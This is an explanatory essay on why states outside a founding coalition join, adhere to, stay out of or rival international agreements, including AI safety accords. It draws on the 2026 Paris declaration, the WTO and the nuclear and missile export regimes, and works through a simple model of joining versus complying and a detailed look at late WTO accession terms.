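# How states outside a founding coalition come to accept or resist AI safety agreements

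## What can a state do when others have already written the rules?

On 9 November 2026, nine governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in Paris. Government.nl's copy lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, followed by nine companies. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American, but neither the United States nor China is among the governments. Either could still sign. An earlier copy, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists only six governments and notes that the text "remains open to new endorsements".

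Rules for dangerous or valuable technology often begin with a few states agreeing on a text, which other states receive afterwards with more or less room to change it. The states that write an agreement's first rules and decide who may join later are its founding coalition. An outside state had no part in writing the rules and is not a member. If it later becomes a member, it is a late joiner, and the formal process of joining is accession. Its entry terms are everything it must accept to get in, including both one-time and continuing obligations. Adherence is a looser commitment in which a government promises on its own account to follow a group's rules, without membership or a vote. Defection means breaking or leaving an agreement after joining it, so a state that never joined cannot defect, though it can still do the agreement a good deal of harm.

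### What an AI safety agreement might require

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, so its makers cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Because the most capable models keep changing, a rule that names particular models or a particular level of ability becomes outdated much faster than a rule about reactors.

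An agreement on such models could require testing before release. The Paris signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to models escaping human control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. An agreement could also require a government that sees a model misbehave to report the incident to the others. The Paris text is weaker on this point, since the signatories agreed only that sharing such information has value and that they will explore whether a mechanism for it would help.

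Limits on training would go further. States might cap the computing power a developer may use to train one model, or halt training until a model passes certain tests. The declaration contains no cap. Its closest provision is a promise by developers to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training. Inspection would go further still, because it lets outsiders in. It is one form of verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. The declaration sets up no inspectorate. The Dutch copy includes the word "verification" in its list of urgent matters, but the same sentence in the earlier Canadian copy does not.

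These demands place very different burdens on states. Filing an incident report takes some staff time and may embarrass the government. A cap on training could make a country lose its technical lead, and inspectors would have to enter data centres that many governments regard as strategic assets. No one can therefore say whether outside states will accept an AI safety agreement without specifying which of these demands it contains.

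### Three older regimes

AI agreements are too new to have much of a record with states that join late, but three bodies that govern trade, nuclear exports and missile exports have dealt with such states for decades.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers treaties on trade in goods and services and on intellectual property. It opened on 1 January 1995 with 128 original members, which came from an older pact, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Thirty years of WTO accessions* (2025). The WTO's annual report for 2025 counted 166 members, so 38 have joined since. Members' share of world trade has grown from 87 per cent to over 98 per cent. Membership is legally binding. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can bring it before a panel, and if the complaint succeeds and nothing changes, the complainant can win authority to retaliate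 with tariffs. However, the appeals body above the panels stopped hearing cases in December 2019, when it ran short of judges, and losing parties have since been able to stall a ruling by appealing. Formally, a state may join on whatever terms it and the WTO agree, provided two thirds of the members approve, but in practice the whole membership decides by consensus, according to *Member countries during GATT and WTO* from GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg.

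The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets conditions on exports of nuclear material, equipment and know-how. It began in 1974 and 1975, after India exploded a nuclear device that drew on technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The founders were Canada, France, West Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and 48 governments now take part. The group's Trigger List covers items such as reactors and enrichment plants. A supplier may send these to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state accepts full-scope safeguards, meaning that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors all its nuclear material. A second list, the Dual-Use List, covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses. Members added it in 1992, after Iraq had bought such goods to build equipment that nobody would sell it complete. The group's guidelines do not bind governments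 in international law. Each government writes them into its own export rules and decides its own licences. A new member must be invited by consensus and accept the guidelines in full. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by a Washington research organisation, dates this procedure to a 1993 meeting in Lucerne.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) does a similar job for missiles. The G7 countries (Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) formed it in 1987. It now has 35 members, the most recent being India, which joined in 2016. It mainly restricts exports of rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members are to refuse nearly all exports of these systems, whatever the buyer wants them for, and may never export factories that make them. The regime is a political understanding with no treaty,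 secretariat or provision for verification. If one member has doubts about another, the two talk. Existing members must all agree to admit a new one. According to the MTCR, they tend to consider whether the applicant has effective export controls and whether its entry would strengthen non-proliferation.

A state that joins the WTO immediately gains the right, with some exceptions, to the tariff that each other member gives its most favoured trading partner, and a panel will hear its complaint if a member charges more. Even after the tariff increases of 2025, such terms covered about 74 per cent of world trade in goods, by the WTO's figures. The two suppliers' groups offer no such benefit. MTCR members have stated outright that membership gives nobody a right to buy technology from anyone else. The Nuclear Suppliers Group demands the same assurances from members as from everyone else, and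 cites this in answer to the charge that it discriminates. A new member of either group learns which exports the others have refused and helps to write the lists. Because both groups work by consensus, it can also block a decision on its own, which gives existing members good reason to be careful about whom they admit.

Existing rules also affect outside states in different ways. A country outside the WTO mainly misses out on the benefits of membership, whereas a country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group must satisfy conditions it had no vote on whenever it tries to buy a reactor. The Paris declaration has no court and offers no trade benefit, and so far it looks much more like the suppliers' groups. The WTO's experience is relevant to AI only to the extent that membership in an AI agreement comes with a comparable benefit, such as access to advanced chips or models.

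### Five options for an outside state

The most obvious course is to join. Comoros became the WTO's 165th member on 21 August 2024, after negotiating its terms for 17 years (UN, 2024). According to the WTO (2026), Uzbekistan applied in December 1994, and its talks stopped for 15 years before resuming in 2020. In November 2026, its negotiators still had to settle farm support and several unpassed laws (WTO, 2026).

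A state can also adhere to a group's rules without joining the group. Kazakhstan, Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia do this with the MTCR's rules. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's set procedure, a government writes to the head of the IAEA that it will follow the group's guidelines, in a letter meant for publication. The group's chair then keeps that government informed of changes to the guidelines, but the government has no say in them.

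A state can stay out, as North Korea has stayed out of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) while developing ballistic missiles. A membership list doesn't show which outsiders never applied and which were rejected, and the two groups may behave quite differently. China applied to the MTCR in 2004 and pledged at the same time to follow its guidelines. Members rejected the application out of concern that Chinese entities were still supplying sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea, according to *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group.

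A state with enough to offer, or a powerful enough backer, can bargain for an exemption. In 2008 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver, lifting a rule for that state alone. The waiver opened nuclear trade to a country that had stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. The United States pressed for it, and some members were reluctant. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* records one condition of the waiver, that members must regularly tell the group which transfers to India they have approved.

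Finally, dissatisfied states can build a rival institution. In development finance, China had long wanted more votes at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. This option demands the most of a state, since it takes money and willing partners. A new body is not always a rival, however. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration under an initiative called Pax Silica, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. It covers the protection of AI supply chains, so it does not compete with the Paris declaration.

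States combine these moves and switch between them. India promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines in 2008, the year of its nuclear waiver. It applied for membership in June 2015, Italy blocked the application that October, and India joined in 2016. It remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China joined both the WTO and the Nuclear Suppliers Group late, and is outside the MTCR. These choices must therefore depend on the terms on offer and the members' interests, not only on a fixed national attitude to other people's rules.

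### Accepting rules, complying with them, and having no reason to break them

A state can accept a rule with a signature or a letter, but to comply, its officials must refuse the licence, file the report or stop the shipment. Even members in good standing can fall far short of this. In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that 65 per cent of MTCR members were failing to report their export denials on time. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, which cites the figure, adds that slow or missing reports have continued.

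Another MTCR rule depends on prompt reporting of refusals. Members promise to consult one another before selling an item that a fellow member has refused to sell, so that the buyer cannot simply get it from another member. A government cannot consult about a refusal it has not heard of. The finding shows that a majority of a small group of broadly friendly states can accept a duty and then not perform it. It does not show whether the late reporters were careless or were protecting a sale, and those causes would call for different remedies.

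A state can also comply only in part. According to the Arms Control Association, China no longer sells complete missile systems and has tightened its export controls, but its application to join the MTCR failed because sensitive technology was still flowing from Chinese entities. The MTCR's rules would therefore look successful to someone counting finished missiles, but not to someone counting components and know-how.

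Rules can also get credit for conduct that would have happened without them. Iceland has belonged to the MTCR since 1993 and to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2009, but it has no missile industry and no nuclear power plants. Its clean record is therefore almost no evidence of whether either set of rules can hold back a government that wants to sell. The useful cases are states that had something to give up, such as a customer, a weapons programme or a protected industry. Even for these states, it is hard to work out what they would have done without the rules, because nobody can observe that directly.

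The problem is likely to be worse with AI because so few countries have frontier developers. A government with none on its territory could accept a cap on training and comply fully without changing anything, and it would still count as a supporter. If a company there later grew large enough for the cap to bind, the government would face its first real decision about compliance, perhaps many years after signing.

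## When does it pay an outside state to join, and then to comply?

A government deciding whether to join an agreement compares being inside it with being outside it. If a rule later becomes a burden, the government compares what it could gain by breaking the rule with what it would lose if the other members found out. A state can have good reason to join and little reason to comply, so an agreement can end up with members who will not keep it. The founding coalition influences both decisions through the terms it sets, and its first choice is how many states to begin with.

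### Why founders start small

An agreement is deep if it makes its members change a lot of what they do. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argued that an agreement that starts with a few committed states and admits less committed ones later will tend to end up deeper than one that starts with everybody. The founders control the standard for admission and how quickly and in what order candidates join.

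*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) illustrates their reasoning with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. State 1 wants the strictest limit on pollution, state 11 wants the loosest, and the members vote on a single limit that applies to all of them. If all eleven join and a simple majority decides, they adopt the limit that state 6 prefers, because state 6 is in the middle and its limit beats any other proposal. If only states 1 to 5 join, they adopt the stricter limit that state 3 prefers. The founders therefore do best to delay admitting the others until those states also want stricter limits.

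Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume that decisions require a two-thirds majority, which helps the founders further. Suppose states 1 to 5 have set the limit where state 3 wants it, and then admit the other six states at once. Any change now needs eight of the eleven votes. States 1, 2 and 3 will not vote to relax the limit, so it can be relaxed only if all the others agree, including state 4. If the states' preferences are evenly spaced, state 4 will accept nothing looser than what state 5 prefers. The limit therefore stays stricter than state 6 would like, even though state 6 is now the middle member.

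Gilligan objects that all this depends on every member having the same limit, which many agreements don't require. Under the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, American, Japanese and Canadian levels all differed. If terms can differ, two states keen to cut pollution have no reason to pollute more when a reluctant third joins, because the third wants to keep its own pollution high and gains nothing from theirs.

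In Gilligan's example of five states, the broader agreement also produces deeper cuts. Each state would like the other four to stop polluting. Without an agreement, four of them would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2. An agreement that excludes the fifth state reduces total pollution from 6 units to about 3.5, while one that includes it reduces the total to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts its emissions by only a third, but in return three of the others accept far deeper cuts than they would have made without it.

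The terms of that agreement are uneven. The state that proposes it keeps about half its emissions, while three identical states keep only 11 per cent of theirs, so there is a large advantage in writing the offer. The fifth state has to give up little because the old situation suited it well enough, and it would have done even better by staying out while the others cut their emissions. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that the agreement doesn't take effect until every invited state accepts. That assumption fits a founding negotiation better than it fits late joiners, because the agreement they are considering already exists and will continue without them.

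Gilligan gives two suggestive historical examples. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, and its early members included some of the world's most protectionist states. European monetary union, by contrast, requires all members to share one money supply, and it prompted talk of a hard core that would go ahead while others waited. Later work has complicated the question without settling it. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the supposed dilemma too simple because depth has several dimensions. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off affects a group of states' first agreement but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements.

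For frontier AI, the case for starting small is therefore strongest where one rule must bind every state equally, such as a common ceiling on the computing power used in training. It is weaker for testing and reporting, where a state with no frontier developers could sensibly have lighter duties. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement wastes incentives on states that would have complied for less, but that separate agreements tailored to each state take more work to negotiate.

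### Joining an agreement and ending up worse off

In Gilligan's model, a state signs only if signing leaves it better off than it was before the treaty. Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the World*, argues that real states sometimes join agreements that leave them worse off than before. Founders who gain from cooperating with each other can often proceed whether or not a third state joins, which Gruber calls "go-it-alone power". Once they do, the third state can no longer return to the earlier situation and must either join or be left out. It may well join even though it would have preferred no agreement at all, so its voluntary signature doesn't prove that it gained.

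Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Canada and the United States had already had a free trade agreement since 1989, so when Mexico negotiated NAFTA, its government could no longer choose a North America without a free trade agreement. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber suggests that many developing countries took up free trade defensively, because they did not want to be left behind by their neighbours.

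It is hard to prove that any particular state joined out of fear, since a government that did so has every reason to call membership a success. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance credits him with new insight into why states join but rejects his explanation of why international institutions have grown in number and strength. Gruber's reasoning about why states join holds without that explanation. Founders affect both what members receive and how well off outsiders are left, and a state's decision to join depends on the difference between the two.

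### A simple model of the two decisions

Gilligan's treaty must offer each state enough to sign, and enough not to cheat afterwards. The illustration below applies these two conditions to a single outside state facing an existing agreement. Its numbers don't describe any real country.

Membership is worth V to the state in each period, and complying with the rules reduces that by C. Staying outside is worth O. Joining also brings a one-time loss of K. Governments care more about the present than the future, so a payoff one period away is worth only a fraction, d, of the same payoff today. A payoff of x in every period is therefore worth x + dx + d²x + …, which adds up to x/(1 − d).

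A state that joins and complies gets V − C in every period and pays K once. A state that stays out gets O in every period. It therefore pays to join if

(V − C)/(1 − d) − K ≥ O/(1 − d).

Now suppose the state is a member and has one opportunity to cheat, which would bring it a one-time gain, G. There is a chance, q, that the other members catch it and expel it for good. If it complies, it receives

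(V − C) + [d/(1 − d)] × (V − C),

where the first term is the current period and the second is everything after it. If it cheats, it receives

(V − C) + G + [d/(1 − d)] × [qO + (1 − q)(V − C)],

because from the next period onwards it has a chance q of being outside and a chance 1 − q of carrying on as before. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that it pays to comply if

G ≤ q × [d/(1 − d)] × [(V − C) − O].

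The right-hand side is the largest temptation the state will resist, which equals the chance of expulsion multiplied by the future value of what the state would lose if expelled. K does not appear in it because the state has already paid this entry price and will not get the money back whether it cheats or not. C and O do appear because they recur in every later period.

In this example, V = 10, C = 4, O = 3, d = 0.9, q = 0.5, K = 5 and G = 8. Joining is worth 6/0.1 − 5 = 55 and staying out is worth 3/0.1 = 30, so the state joins. It then complies, because the gain from cheating is 8, which is below the limit of 0.5 × 9 × (6 − 3) = 13.5.

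If the founders permanently hold this state to terms they do not accept themselves, C rises from 4 to 6. Joining is then worth 4/0.1 − 5 = 35, which is still more than 30. But the limit falls to 0.5 × 9 × (4 − 3) = 4.5, which is less than the gain of 8 from cheating, so the state cheats. The founders would see the state join and later violate the agreement.

With the other numbers unchanged, the state joins if C is at most 6.5 but complies only if C is at most about 5.2, so at values in between it joins and then does not comply.

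The founders could have taken the same amount from the state by raising the entry price instead. An extra cost of 2 in every period is worth 2/0.1 = 20 in total. Adding that 20 to the entry price raises K to 25, and joining is again worth 35. But the limit on temptation stays at 13.5, so the state complies.

| Terms | C | O | K | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Largest temptation resisted | Result when G = 8 |
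|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 4 | 3 | 5 | 55 | 30 | 13.5 | Joins and complies |
| Lasting extra burden | 6 | 3 | 5 | 35 | 30 | 4.5 | Joins and cheats |
| Same burden, all paid at entry | 4 | 3 | 25 | 35 | 30 | 13.5 | Joins and complies |
| Lasting extra burden, with a penalty of 2 on outsiders | 6 | 1 | 5 | 35 | 10 | 13.5 | Joins and complies |

The model therefore predicts that lasting burdens threaten compliance more than one-off burdens of the same total size. Scholars can test this against the record of states that joined late, although they disagree about whether treaties change behaviour at all.

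The model holds G at 8 when C rises, but a state often cheats by dropping the duty that burdens it, so a heavier duty also makes cheating more profitable. This strengthens the case against lasting burdens. The model also assumes that expulsion is permanent. If an expelled state could rejoin at once by paying the entry price of 5 again, it would lose only that 5, and the largest temptation it would resist under the original terms would drop from 13.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. K would then affect compliance again, and a high entry price would help it.

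### Making it costly to stay out

The last row of the table adds a penalty of 2 per period that members impose on any state outside the agreement, which lowers O from 3 to 1. Staying out is now worth only 10, so joining looks much better. The limit on temptation also rises back to 13.5, because an expelled state would face the same penalty. A harsh enough penalty can therefore make a state keep to terms it would otherwise break.

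The same numbers can illustrate Gruber's argument. Suppose the state received 5 per period before the founders acted. Under the lasting extra burden, it receives 4 as a member and would receive 3 outside. It therefore joins, even though it is worse off than before the agreement. With the penalty in place it also complies, so the founding coalition could not tell from its record that the agreement had left it worse off.

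The best-known model of penalties on non-members is the climate club in Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015). A country that cuts its carbon emissions bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to others, so each country would rather leave the cutting to the rest. Members of Nordhaus's club must keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution their production causes. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, with target prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per ton of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

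With no tariff, no region joined at any target price. At the two lowest target prices, tariffs of 2 per cent or more were enough for full participation. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent or more secured over 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not achieve full participation, because a higher target price raises C in the joining condition, sharply here, without increasing the harm a given tariff does to outsiders. At mid-range tariffs, a club that aimed for $100 produced a lower average world carbon price than one that aimed for $50, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff.

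In Nordhaus's worked example, the target is $25 and the United States is considering whether to join a club that already includes every other high-income country. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off without tariffs, but $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4 per cent tariff. The tariff makes this difference because, by joining, the United States would gain $36.7 billion from charging it to countries still outside and avoid the $15.6 billion it would lose by facing the tariff itself. The gain from charging the tariff shrinks as the club grows, because fewer countries remain outside, and the last country to join would not receive it at all.

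Nordhaus gets these results by assuming that new trade rules forbid outsiders from retaliating, and he warns that tying a climate agreement to the trading system would put that system at risk. He also assumes that every region that joins charges the carbon price it promised, so the simulations provide evidence about the joining condition but almost none about compliance. Across the 40 versions with a tariff, regions ended up worse off than with no cooperation in 12 per cent of cases, mostly South Africa and Eurasia, whose economies depend heavily on carbon. These are the losers Gruber describes, although Nordhaus finds that every region would prefer a club with modest carbon prices to no club.

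### Where the model fails

The compliance condition depends on other members expelling a state that cheats, which they may not want to do. In Gilligan's model, members punish a cheat by returning to their old levels of pollution for a while, which hurts all of them. Nordhaus writes of this general problem that "the punishments punish the punishers", and favours tariffs partly because small ones can benefit the country that imposes them. Most penalties lack this advantage. Members that expel a state lose its cooperation, its information and perhaps its market, and in a body that works by consensus, a single ally of that state may be able to block the expulsion.

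In the model, q is the chance that a state that cheats is caught and expelled. Under the original terms, the state complies only if q is at least about 0.3. Verification might catch nine cheats in ten, but if the members would expel only one in four of those they caught, q would be 0.225 and the state would cheat. Even if verification caught every cheat, q would rise only to 0.25, which is still too low to make the state comply.

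Status and resentment are harder to fit into the model. A government may join a body because membership marks its country as a major power, or refuse terms that would benefit it because they single it out. One could add such feelings to V and C, but nobody knows how to measure them, so the model could be made to fit any decision and would explain nothing. They also cast doubt on the result that K drops out of the compliance condition. If the public goes on resenting a humiliating concession made to join, K does lasting political damage and no longer drops out. It may even be easier to stir up anger about one large concession than about a dull annual obligation.

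Governments also change. The cabinet that signs may value membership at 10, while the one in office when the temptation arises may value it at 7. A leader who expects to lose office soon will also care less about the future. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.7 under the original terms, the state still joins, but the largest temptation it resists is 3.5. Gruber, in *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations*, asks whether the threat of such turnover helps explain why so many recent international arrangements, including the European Monetary System, the forerunner of the single currency, leave room to revise their terms later. This flexibility can keep a new government from leaving, though it also gives every member a reason to reopen the bargain.

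The most serious difficulty is that the founders may not control O, because a strong enough outside state can improve its own alternative by building a rival institution. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane 2014) examines what happens when a group of dissatisfied states, sometimes with other organisations, cannot change an existing institution from within. The group either moves the issue to another existing body with more favourable rules or creates a new body to compete with the old one. In global health, donor governments, international organisations and private foundations created a new body, the vaccine alliance GAVI, which challenged the authority of the World Health Organization.

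Morse and Keohane argue that such a challenge can succeed only if the dissatisfied group has somewhere else to go, which depends heavily on power. One would normally expect the existing institution to adapt rather than lose authority. It may not adapt because its members doubt that the group will leave, or because one with a veto prefers things as they are. The UN Security Council made only minor changes to its list of terrorism suspects while governments complained that people on the list had no proper means of appeal. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that put the sanctions into effect. The following year, the Council created an ombudsperson to hear requests for removal from the list.

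Rich states have also used this option, including against poorer ones. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad, but developing countries resisted it at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country has one vote. The United States and other developed countries took the issue to the trade negotiations that created the WTO. According to Morse and Keohane, developing countries then had to accept a nearly finished text on intellectual property or lose the benefits of lower tariffs. Changing the forum improved developed countries' alternatives and worsened those of developing countries.

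In the model, if a rival institution raises O from 3 to 5, joining under the original terms is still just worthwhile, at 55 against 50. But the largest temptation the state resists falls to 4.5, as it did under the lasting extra burden, so the state cheats. A state that had joined years earlier on fair terms and kept every rule since would also cheat. Founders could respond by lowering C to 2, which would bring the limit back to 13.5. An outsider with a believable alternative can therefore win better terms without building anything. Whether any AI body, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that China proposed in 2025, could have this effect depends on how much it offers members that the founders of other agreements withhold.

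## What does it cost to join the World Trade Organization late?

Article XII of the Marrakesh Agreement, the treaty that created the WTO, sets no conditions for joining beyond "terms to be agreed", so an applicant learns what is required only by negotiating. It must change its laws before entry and, for as long as it remains a member, keep promises that many earlier members never had to make.

### From application to membership

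In 1995, WTO staff drew up the procedure for joining, as Hussain explains in *The accession process* (2012). A government applies, and the members set up a working party, open to any member, to examine the application. According to *Committing to Grow* (Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024), working parties have had between 17 and 62 members, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States have sat on every one.

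The applicant submits a long memorandum on its trade laws and policies, on average two years after applying. Members send written questions, the applicant answers them, and about a year later the working party holds its first meeting. More questions follow each meeting. The aim is to find every law that conflicts with WTO rules and settle how the applicant will change it. Viet Nam answered 3,511 questions over 14 meetings, and Russia's working party met 31 times.

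Any interested member can hold separate talks with the applicant about access to the applicant's market. The strictest terms agreed in these talks then apply to all members, according to a fact sheet from FES Geneva (2009), the Geneva office of a German political foundation. If the applicant promises one member a tariff of at most 10 per cent on cars and another at most 8 per cent, it can charge no member more than 8 per cent.

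The results of these talks go into one package. It contains the applicant's schedules for goods and services, the working party's report recording the applicant's commitments, and a protocol of accession that makes everything binding. The working party adopts the package by consensus, and then the WTO's General Council or ministerial conference does the same. Finally, the applicant ratifies the protocol under its own law and becomes a member 30 days after notifying the WTO. The process has no fixed schedule, according to *WTO Accessions*, a guide from the US Trade Representative.

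Uzbekistan's talks show how long the last stages can take. Early in 2026 the European Union prepared its position in case ministers approved the country's entry that March, but they did not. After the working party's 13th meeting in July, members sent more than 150 further written questions, according to the Uzbek state news agency UZA's *Jahon savdo tashkilotiga a’zolik jarayoni bo‘yicha muzokaralar davom etmoqda* (2026). By early October Uzbekistan had finished bilateral talks with 33 members and settled nine of the commitment paragraphs in the draft report. It was asking for the farm subsidy allowance that the general rules give developing countries.

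Later that month Uzbekistan also concluded its talks with Kazakhstan, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Узбекистан и Казахстан завершили переговоры о вступлении в ВТО* (2026). Kazakhstan had negotiated for about 20 years before it joined in 2015. Once a late joiner becomes a member, it has the same right to make demands of new applicants that earlier members had when it applied.

The WTO's database of accession commitments lists 38 late joiners, most recently Comoros and Timor-Leste in August 2024. The 38 took about 10.5 years on average to join, or almost 13 for the least developed countries, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. These averages cover only completed accessions. After the two 2024 entries, UNCTAD counted 22 governments still negotiating, and they had already spent 19.5 years on average in the process.

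### Why the applicant has so little leverage

In an ordinary round of trade talks, each government lowers its tariffs in return for lower tariffs elsewhere. In talks to join the WTO, only the applicant makes new concessions. Existing members negotiated their tariffs earlier, and the applicant will benefit from them once it joins, so its only leverage is that it can decline to join.

Article XII doesn't limit the terms of entry, so members can ask for almost anything, and because they decide by consensus, any one of them can hold up entry until it is satisfied. Delay hurts the applicant more, because it goes without guaranteed treatment in every member's market, while a member that holds out forgoes better access to only one. Mexico was the last working-party member to reach a bilateral deal with China, and *The Value of Making Commitments Externally* (Tang and Wei, 2008) argues that this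 largely determined when China joined.

A member can also let an applicant in but refuse to apply WTO rules to trade between them. Under the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a member lost this right once it opened bilateral negotiations with the applicant, but the WTO removed that restriction. The United States negotiated with Georgia, the Kyrgyz Republic and Mongolia and then withheld WTO treatment from them, according to Tang and Wei.

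Many former colonies had joined the GATT without negotiating. Under its Article XXVI:5(c), the former ruling power declared that the new state controlled its own trade policy, and the state then counted as a member. Existing members could not block its entry and so could not demand reforms. More than 60 territories joined this way, 18 of them between 1990 and 1994, just before the route closed. Other developing countries had to negotiate, but they often promised only not to raise their tariffs above a ceiling, frequently 50 per cent or more.

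Cambodia and Algeria, both formerly under French rule, could have entered with France's sponsorship, but Tang and Wei report that both were reluctant to ask for it. Cambodia took ten years to join the WTO, entering in 2004, and Algeria is still outside. How difficult it was to join therefore depended heavily on when and how a state applied, even among states with similar histories.

### What members ask for, and whether they now ask for more

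A WTO-plus obligation is a duty in one state's entry terms that goes beyond what the general WTO agreements require and is just as binding. The entry commitments of Montenegro, Russia, Samoa and Tajikistan, for example, include privatisation plans, although the general agreements don't require members to privatise state companies. Other late joiners have accepted limits on export taxes, which most members remain free to charge.

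Brotto and colleagues count 1,454 commitments specific to one entrant among the 36 states that joined between 1995 and 2023, an average of 40 each. Many of these commitments only restate ordinary rules, so the total is not a count of WTO-plus obligations. The same states also passed 4,905 laws and other legal measures, an average of 136 each. The table gives Brotto and colleagues' figures for some of these states.

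| Late joiner | Year of entry | Years taken | Questions answered | Legal measures | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 1997 | 6 | 146 | 33 | 17 |
| Estonia | 1999 | 6 | 490 | 77 | 24 |
| Cambodia | 2004 | 10 | 460 | 85 | 29 |
| Viet Nam | 2007 | 12 | 3,511 | 184 | 70 |
| Russia | 2012 | 19 | 2,566 | 529 | 163 |
| Laos | 2013 | 16 | 1,224 | 159 | 26 |
| Kazakhstan | 2015 | 20 | 1,900 | 412 | 118 |
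| Liberia | 2016 | 9 | 264 | 102 | 31 |

Critics say that members have made the terms of entry harsher over time, and the averages support them. In a sample of 32 late joiners, those that entered by 2000 made 25 commitments on average, and those that entered later made 51. But a few large economies account for much of the increase. The median, which they barely affect, rose from 26 to 37.

The number of commitments barely changed for the poorest entrants. Nepal made 25 and Cambodia 29 in 2004, compared with 26 for Laos, 28 for Yemen and 31 for Liberia about a decade later. These counts give equal weight to a promise to publish regulations and a promise to sell a state company, so they can miss changes in how demanding the commitments are. They suggest that the charge is truer of large and middle-income applicants than of the poorest. The much larger change came in 1995, when every new applicant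 had to negotiate over a far wider set of rules.

### Which applicants get lighter terms

The poorest applicants also faced lighter demands on tariffs. Pelc (2011), in *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?*, examined 18 recent entrants product by product, controlling for each product's tariff before entry and for differences between the countries. Applicants with more valuable markets had to open them further. Pelc attributes this to existing members' exporters, who press their governments hardest where they expect to sell most.

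Middle-income applicants got the strictest terms. Pelc argues that members demand less of the poorest countries because WTO norms call for restraint, while the richest applicants have more skilled negotiators. Democracies opened their economies more overall but resisted more strongly in key industries. Neumayer's 2013 study of who joins working parties is also about how members use accession talks to delay entry and extract concessions.

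But trade interests don't explain everything. In *Joining the Club* (2017), Davis and Wilf studied applications to the GATT and the WTO from 1948 to 2014, measuring how long 144 countries took to apply once eligible and how long 80 applicants then took to negotiate their entry. They measured political closeness mainly by how similarly a country voted to the United States in the UN General Assembly, but also by its level of democracy and its alliances with members.

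Politically closer countries applied sooner. A country that voted about as Bolivia did during the Cold War was 23 percentage points more likely to apply in its first year of eligibility than one that voted about as Bulgaria did in the early 1980s. Davis and Wilf estimate that the same difference in voting would also make an applicant about one and a half times as likely to complete its talks in any given year. An applicant's openness to trade and its trade with members had no significant link to the length of negotiations.

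South Korea, an American ally, joined the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, in 1967 after only three working-party meetings. It kept many of its trade barriers, and the United States had dropped its demands on cars. Iran applied to the WTO in 1996, but the United States refused to let a working party form until 2005, when Washington and European governments offered one as an incentive in nuclear talks. Iran then took four years to submit the required memorandum on its trade policies, so it was partly responsible for the later delay.

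Davis and Wilf don't claim to have proved that politics caused the difference. Their evidence on entry terms is weaker. It consists of simple correlations in which politically closer countries made smaller tariff cuts and fewer commitments. The two explanations are compatible, since exporters may decide what members demand while foreign ministries decide how hard to press. Davis's 2023 book, *Discriminatory Clubs*, extends the geopolitical argument to other international organisations. If an AI agreement had equally open-ended entry terms, its founders could also reward friends and delay rivals for reasons unrelated to safety.

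### Vanuatu's eleven-year halt

Vanuatu, a small Pacific island state, applied in 1995, halted its entry in 2001 over the terms, and joined in 2012. It took 16 years to finish answering members' questions, longer than almost any other late joiner. Its working party met only twice, so heavy scrutiny of the kind Russia faced cannot explain most of the delay.

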